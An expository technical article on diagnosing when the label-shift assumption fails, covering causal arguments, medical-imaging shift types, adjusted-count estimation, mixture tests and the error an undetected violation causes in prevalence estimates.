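# Diagnosing when the label-shift assumption fails in real deployment data

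## Label shift and the settings in which it is plausible

Label shift occurs when the proportions of the classes change between training and deployment but the cases within each class look the same. The usual example is a pneumonia detector that a hospital trains on chest X-rays from the summer and uses through the winter. Many more patients have pneumonia in winter, but a pneumonia patient's X-ray looks much the same in both seasons. If that holds, the hospital can estimate the new rate of pneumonia from undiagnosed X-rays and correct the detector for it. If winter pneumonia looks different on an X-ray, the same calculation gives a wrong rate.

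Here x is an input (the X-ray) and y is its true class (pneumonia or not). The source distribution, p, is the distribution of the labelled data used to build and test the classifier. The target distribution, q, is the distribution of the deployment data, which is unlabelled. The class prior p(y), called prevalence in medicine, is the share of source cases in class y, and q(y) is the same share in the target. The class-conditional distribution p(x|y) is the distribution of inputs within class y, so there is one distribution of X-rays for people with pneumonia and another for people without it.

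The joint distribution of inputs and classes splits into two factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y) p(x|y) = p(x) p(y|x)

Label shift assumes that the proportions of the labels change in deployment but the distribution of inputs within each label does not, so the deployment distribution is q(x, y) = q(y) p(x|y). Covariate shift assumes that the mix of inputs changes but the label probabilities for a given input do not, so q(x, y) = q(x) p(y|x).

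Covariate shift and label shift can lead to different conclusions from the same data. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a detector trained on data in which 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. One week in January, it flags 5% of patients. Under covariate shift, a patient with a given X-ray is as likely to have pneumonia as before, whereas under label shift that probability changes with the prevalence of the disease. A cough is more likely to indicate pneumonia during an epidemic than in August, so a detector that still uses August's prior will tend to classify doubtful cases as healthy, and the true rate may well exceed 5%.

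Outside special cases the assumptions exclude each other. If p(y|x) stays fixed while p(x) changes, Bayes' rule gives

q(x|y) = p(x|y) × [q(x)/p(x)] × [p(y)/q(y)]

so p(x|y) survives only if q(x)/p(x) equals q(y)/p(y) at every input that class y can produce. Where two classes can produce the same input, their ratios must then agree, and with only two classes this means that neither prior has moved. Somebody therefore has to choose. Garg, Wu and colleagues, in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, point out that several assumptions can fit the same observations and still call for different corrections, so the choice has to draw on knowledge of how the data arise.

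### The anticausal argument

The usual reason for assuming label shift is causal. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) calls a prediction task anticausal when the class causes the input. Its example is a handwritten digit. A person intends to write a 7, and that intention causes a hand movement that produces an image. A classifier that reads the image infers the cause from its effect. Diagnosing a disease from its symptoms is also anticausal, since the disease produces the symptoms.

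They also use the principle of independence of mechanism and input, which holds that the process turning causes into effects carries no information about how common the causes are. For example, if people write more 7s this year, there is no reason to expect the 7s to look different. So when p(y) changes, p(x|y) should stay the same, and p(y|x) has to change because it depends on both through Bayes' rule. When the input is the cause, the same principle leads to covariate shift.

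An earlier dispute over ROC curves depended on whether the inputs determine the class or the class determines the inputs. An ROC curve plots a classifier's true positive rate against its false positive rate, and Webb and Ting objected that these rates can't be expected to stay constant when class proportions change. Their example was a golfer who plays only on days that are free and pleasant. Suppose a classifier predicts golf from the weather alone. If the golfer gets busier, a larger share of the days without golf are pleasant, so the false positive rate rises. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, accepted this objection for domains like golf, where the inputs determine the class, but rejected it for domains where the class determines the inputs. They gave the example of a factory that coats fluorescent tubes with heated vapour.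 As its heating elements age, more tubes are defective, but the defect looks the same on the test readings.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies the argument outside medicine and manufacturing, to sentiment classification, where the writer's attitude produces the words. The argument does not apply to weather forecasting, where the features (today's atmosphere) cause the label (tomorrow's rain). *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) therefore calls label shift incoherent in that setting.

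Even in an anticausal task, the principle does not guarantee that p(x|y) stays fixed, as label shift requires. It implies only that a change in prevalence gives no reason to expect p(x|y) to change. Something else may have changed p(x|y) in the meantime, and Fawcett and Flach concede that organisms mutate and that equipment can degrade in new ways. A move from one hospital to another changes many things at once, and the causal argument covers only the change in prevalence.

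Label shift is certain only when someone creates it deliberately. If developers reweight or resample a dataset by class, drawing at random within each class, the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Experiments that create label shift this way on standard image datasets therefore test an estimator on data that already satisfies its assumption. They don't measure how often data from hospitals or factories satisfies it.

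### The same mix of cases

The argument has a further condition that is easy to miss, because it sits inside the word "disease". Most classes are collections of subtypes. If k indexes the subtypes of class y, then

p(x|y) = Σₖ p(k|y) p(x|y, k)

Causation can keep each p(x|y, k) fixed, since each subtype produces its own symptoms, but it doesn't fix p(k|y), the mix of subtypes. Fawcett and Flach encountered this in mobile phone fraud. Legitimate customers include business users, teenagers and people who keep a phone for emergencies, and there are different kinds of fraudsters too. When a class grows because one subgroup grew, the class as a whole behaves differently, so a classifier's error rates can change even if behavior within each subgroup stays the same. In medicine this is called the spectrum effect, and the most common subtypes are mild and severe disease.

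Choi (2026), in *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*, notes that label shift may not hold after responses are grouped into coarser classes. Suppose label shift holds exactly for a continuous response, such as a measured property of a chemical compound, and an analyst groups the responses into "target" and "non-target". A change in the distribution of the response will usually change the mix of values within each group, and therefore the distribution of inputs in each group.

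Some familiar lists of label-shift settings therefore seem too broad. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists seasonal patterns, public health interventions, demographic changes and evolving clinical practice as reasons prevalence fluctuates. A seasonal wave of one infection may leave the mix of cases roughly unchanged. Demographic change and new clinical practice affect who falls ill and how early doctors see them, so they are likely to change the mix as well as the prevalence. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) describe patients who reach the ultrasound scanner at different stages of disease because local referral policies differ.

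### Five kinds of shift in medical imaging

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, sort such changes by where in the causal chain they occur. They place a third variable, z, between disease and image to represent the patient's actual anatomy, which no one observes directly and the scanner records imperfectly. Their five kinds of shift follow, with what each means for label shift.

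| Shift | What changes | Examples | Class-conditional distribution of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Anatomy of the people scanned, where the image causes the label | Age, sex, diet, genetics | Generally changes |
| Annotation | The label that a given image receives | Annotation policy, annotator experience | Generally changes |
| Prevalence | Class proportions, where the class causes the image | Baseline prevalence, balance of cases and controls | Stays fixed |
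| Manifestation | The anatomy that goes with a given disease status | How the disease shows in the body | Changes |
| Acquisition | The image that a given anatomy produces | Scanner, resolution, contrast, protocol | Generally changes |

Only prevalence shift is label shift. In an anticausal task, the disease y affects the anatomy z, which affects the image x, so p(x|y) = Σ_z p(x|z) p(z|y). The class prior p(y) is not in this sum, so a change in prevalence alone leaves p(x|y) unchanged. Manifestation shift changes p(z|y) and acquisition shift changes p(x|z), and either is enough to break the label-shift assumption. A change in the age or sex distribution of patients can also break it by changing p(z|y), since a tumour in a young patient may sit in different-looking tissue from a tumour in an old one.

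Whether label shift is plausible also depends on how people are selected into a dataset. Castro and colleagues show that selection based only on the true class leaves p(x|y) unchanged, so a study that over-recruits sick people shifts only the prevalence. Selection that depends on the image changes p(x|y), and selection that depends on both image and class generally does too, as when doctors refer patients for a test because of what they have already seen.

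Real deployments seldom involve only one kind of shift. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) took a model trained on mammograms from Duke University, tested it on images from Emory University and from a software vendor, and judged all five kinds of shift relevant. Prevalence differed, with malignant masses in 36 of 78 Duke test images and 27 of 103 Emory images. But Emory's patients were also younger, its radiologists had apparently drawn looser boxes around the masses, and its machines all came from one manufacturer, while four-fifths of Duke's test images came from another manufacturer's machines. At the same threshold, the model wrongly flagged 18 of 42 benign images at Duke and 65 of 76 at Emory. Under label shift, those two rates would have agreed up to sampling error. The task was anticausal, since biopsies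 had confirmed the diagnoses at both sites, yet p(x|y) still changed.

### Labels that come from the image

The source of a label can reverse the causal direction, so the same archive of photographs can support a label-shift assumption with one set of labels and a covariate-shift assumption with another. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. Editing a photograph of a skin lesion cannot change the result of a biopsy, so predicting that result from the photograph is anticausal. A dermatologist who sorts the same photographs by eye into "benign", "suspicious" and "malignant" would respond to the edit, so in this case the image causes the label. The natural candidate for the stable factor is then p(y|x), which describes how the annotator reads images.

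Many medical labels fall somewhere between a direct record of the disease and a reading of the image. A radiology report reflects what the radiologist saw, but perhaps also a blood test. An expert's visual labels may agree so closely with biopsy that they can stand in for the disease itself, a possibility Castro and colleagues leave open. Jones and Glocker give the example of a language model that extracts disease labels from reports better in some languages than in others, which adds annotation shift. Even in the standard example of label shift, Lipton and colleagues' pneumonia story, the labels record whether a physician diagnosed pneumonia. If the physician did so by looking at the X-ray, the image at least partly causes the label, and the case for label shift is weaker.

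### Estimating the new class proportions

Where label shift does hold, it pays well. Lipton and colleagues turn it into an estimate with a method they call black box shift estimation, since it needs only a classifier's outputs. Let ŷ be the predicted class. The prediction depends on the input alone, so if the inputs within a class keep their distribution, the predictions within that class keep theirs: q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y). A detector that caught 90% of pneumonia cases in August will catch 90% in January. Summing over the true classes gives

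q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ|y) q(y) = Σ_y p(ŷ, y) w(y), where w(y) = q(y)/p(y)

In matrix form this is **C w = μ**. The joint confusion matrix C holds the source share of each combination of predicted and true class, which developers can estimate from held-out labeled data. The vector μ holds the rate at which the classifier predicts each class, which they can estimate by running it on unlabeled target cases. Solving for w and multiplying each weight by the source proportion of its class gives the target class proportions.

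Besides label shift, the method requires that every class present in the target also occur in the source and that C be invertible. C is not invertible if the classifier cannot distinguish some classes. The classifier may otherwise be biased, poorly calibrated or not very accurate. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true weights as both samples grow, though a weak classifier needs more data.

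With two classes the system shrinks to one line. Let s be the sensitivity, f the false positive rate (one minus the specificity) and r the rate of positive predictions in the target. True and false positives together make up r, so r = s q + f (1 − q), where q is now the target prevalence, and therefore

q = (r − f) / (s − f)

This is the adjusted count, which epidemiologists had long before machine learning did. After submitting their paper, Lipton and colleagues learned of a forerunner from 1966. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) shows that the raw share of positive tests is a poor estimate of prevalence, then gives the adjustment. Forman demonstrated the same weakness in a classifier trained on 100 positive and 100 negative examples. It scored nearly 90% on the F-measure, which combines precision and recall, but miscounted the positives as their true share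 changed.

If a test has sensitivity s = 0.90 and false positive rate f = 0.10, and 26% of the target cases test positive, the adjusted count gives a prevalence of (0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.20. At that prevalence, 18 of the 20 people in every 100 who have the disease test positive, as do 8 of the 80 who do not, which adds up to the observed 26%.

If the source prevalence was 5%, the full matrix equation gives the same answer. The top row of C is 0.045 and 0.095, the weights are 4 for the diseased class and about 0.84 for the healthy class, and 0.045 × 4 + 0.095 × 0.84 comes to 0.26. The positive rate rose from 14% to 26% while prevalence quadrupled. The weights also correct individual predictions, because q(y|x) is proportional to w(y) p(y|x). The odds of disease are multiplied by 4.75, so a patient whose probability was 30% under the old prior now has a probability of 67%.

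A maximum-likelihood method uses the classifier's full probabilities, while the confusion-matrix method uses only its coarse predictions. Garg and colleagues found that maximum likelihood had a mean squared error two to ten times lower than the confusion-matrix method, provided that the probabilities are well calibrated. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) improves on maximum likelihood by starting from the most confident predictions and updating the prior one case at a time. Both methods still assume that p(x|y) is fixed.

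The correction from 26% to 20% used the old s and f, 0.90 and 0.10, which were measured on source data. The unlabeled target cases supplied only r. The counts from Moffett and colleagues show what can happen when the old rates no longer apply. With Duke's sensitivity of 30 in 36 and false positive rate of 18 in 42, Emory's 91 positives among 103 images give an adjusted count of 112%, while the true share of malignant images was 26%. A share above 100% is impossible, so the error is obvious. The same calculation for two other models in the study gives 68% and 79%, which are possible values and so don't reveal the error.

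## What unlabeled deployment data can and cannot reveal

In the earlier example, a positive rate of 26% gave a prevalence of 20%, provided that sensitivity and specificity were both still 90%. The same positive rate could come from a screening program in which prevalence is 10%, sensitivity is still 90%, and specificity has dropped to about 81%. Of every 100 people, 10 have the disease, and 9 of those test positive. The other 17 positives come from the 90 people without the disease, which is a false positive rate of about 19%.

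If label shift holds, 69% of the people who test positive have the disease. If specificity has instead dropped to 81%, only 35% of them do, and the test's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 82%. If sensitivity stays at 90%, any prevalence up to about 29% can produce the observed positive rate, given the right specificity. If sensitivity can change as well, any prevalence from 0 to 100% can produce it.

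More detailed records don't necessarily help. Suppose the program keeps complete scans and blood values for 1,000 people. If label shift holds, 200 of them have the disease and 800 do not. Suppose instead that only 100 have the disease, and another 100 have a different condition that produces the same distribution of scans and blood values. In both cases, the inputs of 200 people come from the diseased distribution and those of 800 come from the healthy one. The positive rate is still 26%, since 90% of 200 plus 10% of 800 is 260. Because q(x) is also the same at every x, no amount of unlabeled data can distinguish a prevalence of 20% from one of 10%.

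The target distribution factors as q(x, y) = q(x) q(y|x), and unlabeled data determine only q(x), so they are consistent with any choice of q(y|x). *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) applies this to a classifier's accuracy. If the inputs look the same as before, an estimate that accuracy has not changed can be arbitrarily wrong, because the labels for those inputs could be anything. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) reaches the same negative result for a monitor that tracks how much each feature contributes to a model's predictions. Those contributions depend only on the model and the inputs, so they stay the same if only the relationship between inputs and labels changes. A similar impossibility holds for prediction sets with a guarantee for each class,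 and *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) treats pure label shift as the boundary case.

Under label shift, the prevalence is identifiable because 20% is the only value that fits the data if the error rates are unchanged. Chen and colleagues define identifiability for a broader kind of shift, and their definition explicitly compares the true target distribution only with alternatives that satisfy the same assumption. A proof of identifiability is therefore not evidence that the assumption is true.

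### The mixture condition

Unlabeled data can still contradict label shift. If the inputs within each class keep their distribution, the target inputs must be a mixture of the source classes:

q(x) = Σ_y q(y) p(x|y)

Lecestre (2025), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, writes the source and target input distributions as mixtures of the same components with different weights. The weights can be recovered only if the components are linearly independent, meaning that no class's distribution is a combination of the others. With two classes, the possible target distributions under label shift form a line segment from p(x|healthy) to p(x|diseased), and the prevalence determines the point on it. If q(x) lies off the segment, label shift is false. A q(x) on the segment is consistent with label shift but doesn't establish it, because the look-alike condition also puts q(x)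 there.

This check is very weak when the classifier outputs only positive or negative predictions. Under label shift, the positive rate r is a weighted average of the sensitivity s and the false positive rate f, so it must lie between f and s. Any value in that interval fits some prevalence. In the screening program, the interval runs from 10% to 90%. If a faulty machine pushed the positive rate from 14% to 80%, the adjusted count would give a prevalence of 87.5%, which is alarming but possible. A more accurate classifier widens the interval and weakens the check further. If the classifier made no errors on the source data (f = 0 and s = 1), no positive rate could contradict label shift.

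Even a positive rate outside the interval may be due to sampling error. In Moffett and colleagues' breast-mass data, the adjusted count was 112% because the positive rate at Emory (88%) was higher than the sensitivity at Duke (83%). This is weak evidence against label shift, because the sensitivity was estimated from only 36 malignant images and the 5-point gap has a standard error of about 7 points. Samples of this size could produce such a gap under label shift if nearly all the Emory masses were malignant. The violation is evident from the biopsy results, which showed that only 26% were malignant.

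Standard methods tend to discard impossible estimates, which are evidence against the label-shift assumption. Lipton and colleagues set negative class weights to zero before retraining a classifier, because a negative weight would reward errors. Other estimators clip prevalence estimates to between 0 and 100%. These repairs are sensible, but an analyst who sees only the repaired number doesn't know that the original was impossible.

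*From Matrix Inversion to Constraints* (Li, Han and Ma, 2026) describes a method that could turn the same evidence into a formal test. The method puts a confidence interval around every entry of the confusion matrix and around the target rate of each predicted class, then finds the region of all non-negative class weights that fit within these intervals. If label shift holds, this region contains the true weights with at least a chosen probability, say 95%. It would then be empty at most 5% of the time, so an empty region is grounds for rejecting label shift at the 5% level. Li and colleagues instead treat an empty region as a numerical problem and set the affected weight to zero.

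### Why scores and extra features help

Hard predictions give only a weak test of label shift because they supply no more equations than there are unknowns. With K classes, there are K − 1 unknown proportions, because the proportions add up to one. A classifier that predicts one of K classes supplies K − 1 independent rates. Solving for the proportions uses all of these equations, so the only remaining check is whether the proportions lie between 0 and 1.

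If the outputs fall into more categories than there are classes, there are more equations than unknown prevalences. Suppose the program sorts screening test scores into three bands and counts high and middle scores as positive. The table compares what label shift predicts at 20% prevalence with what happens if prevalence is 10% and all the new false positives have middle scores.

| Score band | Diseased people, source | Healthy people, source | All target cases, label shift at 20% | All target cases, 10% with more middle scores |
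|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 2% | 13.6% | 7.8% |
| Middle | 30% | 8% | 12.4% | 18.2% |
| Low | 10% | 90% | 74.0% | 74.0% |

The positive rate is 26% in both target columns, but in the last column the bands imply different prevalences. An adjusted count gives 10% from the high band alone, 46% from the middle band, and 20% from the low band. No single prevalence fits all three, so label shift must be false. Three bands give two independent equations for one unknown, which leaves one equation to check the assumption. A continuous score can give many more equations for checking.

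Running several classifiers on the same cases also provides a check, since under label shift their adjusted counts should agree up to sampling error. The three models at Emory clearly disagreed, but two of their estimates, 68% and 79%, were fairly close to each other and both far too high. Agreement would therefore not have been reassuring, because a change that affects all the classifiers in the same way can leave them agreeing on the wrong number.

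In a simulation with five classes, Li and colleagues show what can happen when no equations are left over. They increased the variance of the inputs within each class by 20%, which breaks label shift, and built prediction sets that should have contained the true class 90% of the time. With the true class weights, the sets contained it only 87% of the time. Sets built from the confidence region for the weights did so 91% of the time with samples of 50 or 500, because the region was wide enough to cover some of the error. With samples of 100,000, the region was much narrower but still rested on the false label-shift assumption, and coverage fell to 87.5%.

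Using the whole input gives the most equations but takes more data. Aliakbarpour, Kumar and Rubinfeld (2019), in *Testing Mixtures of Discrete Distributions*, study the problem for inputs that can take n possible values. Given samples from one distribution, they test whether it is a mixture of two others with an unknown weight or differs from every such mixture by at least ε, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

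Their method for known components first assumes that the distribution is a mixture and estimates the weight. It picks out the inputs that are more likely under one component than the other, and compares how often they occur in the sample with how often they occur under each component. This is an adjusted count, with the chosen inputs as the positives. The method then tests whether the sample is close to the fitted mixture. Estimating the weight takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, regardless of the number n of values the input can take, but testing the fit takes on the order of √n/ε². When n is large, checking whether the data fit label shift therefore takes many more samples than estimating a prevalence under label shift.

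In practice the components are known only through samples, and the number of samples required rises to the order of √n/ε² + n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3). Aliakbarpour and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With ε = 0.1 and constants left out, this is about 5,400 samples for ten yes-or-no features and about 325,000 for twenty. An X-ray has far more possible values than twenty such features, which is a good reason to reduce it to a score first.

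### The test of Vaz, Izbicki and Stern

Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, derive a test for two-class problems from the mixture condition. They use a score g(x), which can be any number computed from the input, such as a classifier's probability of disease. Their "weak prior shift" assumption requires only that the score have the same distribution within each class in training and deployment. For example, a new scanner that brightens every image violates label shift for the images, but weak prior shift still holds if the score doesn't depend on brightness.

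This weaker assumption is enough for their estimator of the prevalence:

(mean score in the target − mean score of source negatives) / (mean score of source positives − mean score of source negatives)

If the score is a hard prediction of 0 or 1, the formula is the adjusted count. The test therefore checks the assumption for the same score that the estimate uses, and a pass with one score doesn't show that the assumption holds for another.

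Let F₁(t), F₀(t) and G(t) be the shares of source positives, source negatives and target cases, respectively, with a score of at most t. Under weak prior shift, a single weight λ between 0 and 1 satisfies λF₁(t) + (1 − λ)F₀(t) = G(t) at every t.

1. For each λ, find the largest vertical gap between the mixture curve and the target curve. This is the Kolmogorov distance.
2. Choose the λ that makes this gap as small as possible. The gap that remains is the test statistic T.
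3. Estimate the prevalence, and estimate a smooth density for the scores of each source class.
4. Simulate many datasets in which the assumption is true. Each has as many source positives, source negatives and unlabeled cases as the real data, and its unlabeled scores come from a mixture at the estimated prevalence.
5. Compute T for each simulated dataset. The p-value is the share of simulated values that are at least as large as the real one.

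Vaz and colleagues print the algorithm with the last inequality reversed, apparently by mistake, since a good fit would then get a small p-value. The simulation is necessary because the standard tables for the Kolmogorov distance don't account for fitting the mixture to the same data.

In the three-band example, the best-fitting mixture has a weight of about 16% and a T of 0.034, so it is off by only 3.4 percentage points even though specificity has fallen by 9 points. With 300 unlabeled cases, sampling error alone would move each cumulative share by about 2 points, so a test could easily miss the problem.

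Vaz and colleagues used simulated scores to measure the test's power, which is how often it rejects the assumption when it is false. In all four scenarios, the prevalence rises from 20% to 60%, the distribution of the positives stays the same, and the distribution of the negatives changes according to a parameter γ.

| Scenario | Source positives | Source negatives | Target negatives | Assumption holds at |
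|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Normal(2, 1) | Normal(0, 1) | Normal(γ, 1) | γ = 0 |
| Exponential | Exponential(5) | Exponential(1) | Exponential(γ) | γ = 1 |
| Gaussian and exponential | Exponential(1) | Normal(1, 1) | Normal(γ, 1) | γ = 1 |
| Beta | Beta(1, 10) | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(γ, 1) | γ = 1 |

The test achieved its 5% level when the assumption held, and its power was generally high when the assumption failed. But the score distributions in these cases are simple, and only one class changes. Vaz and colleagues evaluated their estimators on five real datasets, but only with label shift they had created by resampling. It is still unknown how often the test would catch a violation in a real deployment.

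### Violations that pass the test

The power curves also dipped at some values of γ where the assumption was false. Vaz and colleagues explain this with a counterexample. Suppose the target positives have the same distribution of scores as the source positives, but the target negatives have shifted to that distribution too. Every target case then looks like a source positive. A mixture with λ = 1 fits perfectly, so T is zero apart from sampling error, and the test cannot detect the violation.

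In the Gaussian scenario this happens at γ = 2, where the estimated prevalence is 100% and the true one is 60%. At γ = 1, the fit is close but not perfect. The best mixture has a weight of 80%, which is 20 points too high, and the largest gap between the curves is only about 0.04. The estimated prevalence can therefore be far off even when T is small.

The counterexample sounds contrived because all the negatives have to change. But the same thing happens if only some of them do, as with the look-alike condition in the screening program. Let q be the true prevalence, c the share of people without the disease whose inputs follow the diseased distribution, and d the share of people with the disease whose inputs follow the healthy distribution. The target inputs are then an exact mixture of the source classes, with weight

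λ = q(1 − d) + (1 − q)c

The look-alike condition has q = 0.10, c = 1/9 and d = 0, which gives λ = 0.20. A prevalence of 40% gives the same λ if half of the patients with the disease are at an early stage and their inputs look healthy. Sensitivity is then 50%, and the positive rate is again 26%. The same unlabeled data therefore fit a prevalence of 10%, 20% or 40%, and the test passes in all three cases, regardless of the score or sample size.

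In clinical practice, another illness can resemble the one a classifier looks for, and a screening campaign can bring in patients before their disease shows. Such cases will rarely match the source distributions exactly, but sampling error can hide the difference if the match is close enough. A change in the labelling rule is even harder to detect. If a hospital adopts a stricter definition of pneumonia, the correct labels change while the X-rays stay the same.

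Lipton and colleagues sketch a related check that works on many features at once. They weight each labelled source case by the estimated class weight w(y), so that the source has the target's estimated class proportions. They then use a kernel, a function that measures similarity between inputs, to compare the average features of the reweighted source with those of the unlabeled target. If label shift holds, the remaining difference should be about as large as sampling error. They present this as a way to find out whether label shift is a good approximation. The check can reveal changes that a single score misses, and work on learned representations uses the same reweighted match. But it tests only the mixture condition, so the look-alike condition passes this check too.

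### Tests that detect a change but not its kind

A more common kind of monitoring compares the classifier's outputs before and after deployment. Lipton and colleagues call their version black box shift detection. It uses a two-sample test, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, with the null hypothesis that outputs on held-out source data and on target data have the same distribution.

If label shift holds and the confusion matrix is invertible, the proportions of predicted classes change if and only if the proportions of true classes change. Without label shift, a change in the predicted proportions means only that the input distribution has changed in some way. Lipton and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a test that compares predicted proportions can also detect covariate shift and other changes. Vaz and colleagues point out that such a test assumes label shift and checks whether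 the class proportions have changed, while theirs checks whether label shift is a reasonable assumption.

Shift is much easier to detect in a classifier's outputs than in its inputs, because two-sample tests lose power quickly as the number of dimensions grows. Lipton and colleagues demonstrated this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by removing a share of the fives from the training and validation sets. They then compared the classifier's outputs on the validation set with its outputs on an unaltered test set. With half of the fives missing, their test detected the shift more often than a kernel test on the images did, and its power improved as they trained the classifier for longer. When they removed nothing, false alarms occurred at the expected rate. The experiment included only label shift, so it doesn't show whether the kind of shift can be identified.

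Two changes can also cancel out. At the source prevalence of 5%, the screening program had a positive rate of 14%. If the prevalence falls to 2% while specificity falls from 90% to 87.6%, the positive rate stays at 14%, and a test on hard predictions detects no shift.

The next table shows what each kind of test would do in the screening program with unlimited data, if both tests use the score.

| Change from the source | Two-sample test on scores | Mixture test on scores |
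|---|---|---|
| None | Does not reject | Does not reject |
| Prevalence rises to 20% and label shift holds | Rejects | Does not reject |
| Prevalence rises to 10% and more healthy people have middle scores | Rejects | Rejects |
| Prevalence rises to 10% and one in nine people without the disease has the look-alike condition | Rejects | Does not reject |
| The labelling rule changes and the inputs do not | Does not reject | Does not reject |

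Running both tests makes sense. If only the two-sample test rejects, a change in prevalence alone could explain the result, but so could the look-alike condition. If the mixture test rejects, the analyst should not use the label-shift correction with that score. Pipelines meant to identify the kind of shift in medical images also start from similar comparisons, and the same limit applies to any step that uses no target labels.

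### Recent tests

Several tests from 2026 involve label shift, but they mostly assume it or use target labels. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026) combines a small labeled sample with a larger unlabeled one. The test places a series of simulated bets against the null hypothesis. Wealth grows when the predictions for the unlabeled cases differ from what the null hypothesis implies, and the test rejects the null once wealth passes a threshold. An analyst can check the result at any time without raising the rate of false alarms.

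The interpretation of a rejection depends on an assumption the analyst has to supply. Tenzer and colleagues reason that if p(x|y) is fixed, any deviation in the data must come from a change in the class proportions. If p(x) is fixed instead, a deviation must come from a change in p(y|x). The test remains valid with an inaccurate classifier, but it can mislead if the label-shift assumption is false. For example, if a look-alike condition appeared while the prevalence stayed the same, the test could indicate a change in prevalence that had not happened.

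*Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) checks a previously proposed correction, such as one based on a regulatory specification, against labelled target outcomes as they arrive. It can confirm that the correction is consistent with those outcomes, but it doesn't estimate the size of the shift. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) introduces DetectShift, which has separate tests for changes in the labels, the features and the conditional distributions. Telling these changes apart requires some target labels, because the features alone can't show whether their relationship to the label has changed.

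Engineers face the same problem when they monitor a physical system. *Learning to Test* (Zheng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a system such as a power grid is still safe under new operating conditions, without simulating how it would behave. The test uses only the conditions, such as the loads on the grid, which it reduces to a few learned features. It is valid if these features keep their distribution within the safe cases and within the unsafe ones, so it assumes label shift in the learned features. The usual causal argument doesn't support this assumption here, because the operating conditions cause the failure and not the other way round. Zheng and colleagues therefore violated the assumption by controlled amounts, and found that the test still reached the right decision as long as the violation was smaller than the system's safety margin.

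## How a small violation changes an estimated class proportion

Unlabeled data can't rule out every violation of label shift, so it matters how much harm an undetected one does. For the adjusted count, the answer is exact. Let θ be the true prevalence in the target. The analyst uses the source sensitivity s and false positive rate f, but suppose the classifier's rates on the target cases are s′ and f′. The share of positive predictions is then r = θs′ + (1 − θ)f′. Putting this r into the adjusted count, (r − f)/(s − f), and subtracting θ gives

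error = [θ(s′ − s) + (1 − θ)(f′ − f)] / (s − f)

The numerator is the part of the positive rate that the analyst wrongly attributes to prevalence, and dividing by s − f converts it into prevalence. The estimate also has sampling error.

In the screening program with a true prevalence of 10%, the false positive rate rose from 10% to about 19%. The numerator is 0.9 × 0.089 = 0.08, and dividing it by s − f = 0.8 gives the ten-point error. The error is much larger in the breast-mass data from Moffett and colleagues. Sensitivity rose from 83% at Duke to 96% at Emory, and the false positive rate rose from 43% to 86%, while s − f at Duke was only 0.40. The change in sensitivity added 8 points to the estimate and the change in false positives added 78, so the estimate was 112% when the true share was 26%.

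The formula also works for the score-based estimator of Vaz and colleagues if we replace the two rates with the mean scores of the positives and negatives.

Collecting the terms in θ gives

estimate = (f′ − f)/(s − f) + θ × (s′ − f′)/(s − f)

The estimate is linear in the true prevalence θ, so a violation that happens once and then stays constant distorts the trend less than the level. Suppose the program's false positive rate rises from 10% to 15% and stays there. Every monthly estimate is then about 6 points too high, but a true rise of 10 points in prevalence still appears as a rise of 9.4.

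The two terms can also cancel. If a scanner gets blurrier, sensitivity may fall from 90% to 85% while the false positive rate rises from 10% to 15%. At a prevalence of 50%, these changes offset each other and the estimate is still correct. At 20% the estimate is about 24%, and at 90% it is 85%. A hospital that validates the estimate on a balanced sample would therefore miss these errors. If both rates rise by 5 points, as when every image scores a little higher, the estimate is about 6 points too high at any prevalence.

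### Rare classes

When a class is rare, nearly all the target cases are negatives, so changes in the false positive rate cause most of the error in the estimated proportion. Suppose a disease has a true prevalence of 1% and a test has s = 0.90 and f = 0.05. If the false positive rate rises by one point to 0.06, the positive rate is 0.009 + 0.0594 = 0.0684, and the adjusted count is 0.0184/0.85, or about 2.2%, more than double the true prevalence.

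A one-point change in sensitivity would move the estimate by about a hundredth of a percentage point. If the test lost half its sensitivity, the estimate would fall only to about 0.5%, which is a smaller error than a one-point fall in the false positive rate would cause. If that rate fell to 0.04, the estimate would be slightly below zero, and software that clips negative estimates to zero would report that nobody has the disease.

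More target data narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. The table shows the interval an analyst would typically get when the true prevalence is 1%, assuming s and f are known exactly.

| Target cases | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 0.3% to 4.0% |
| 10,000 | 2.2% | 1.6% to 2.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.2% | 2.1% to 2.2% |

More source data doesn't help either, because it only measures the old values of s and f more precisely. The sampling error it reduces can be large. With 1,000 source negatives, uncertainty about f alone gives the estimate a standard error of 0.8 points. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes this point about an evaluation of language models, in which 48 labelled cases per arm gave an interval of −15 to +20 points for the corrected difference between two arms. A larger labelled sample would narrow that interval,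 but the correction would still assume that the sample's error rates carry over to the target.

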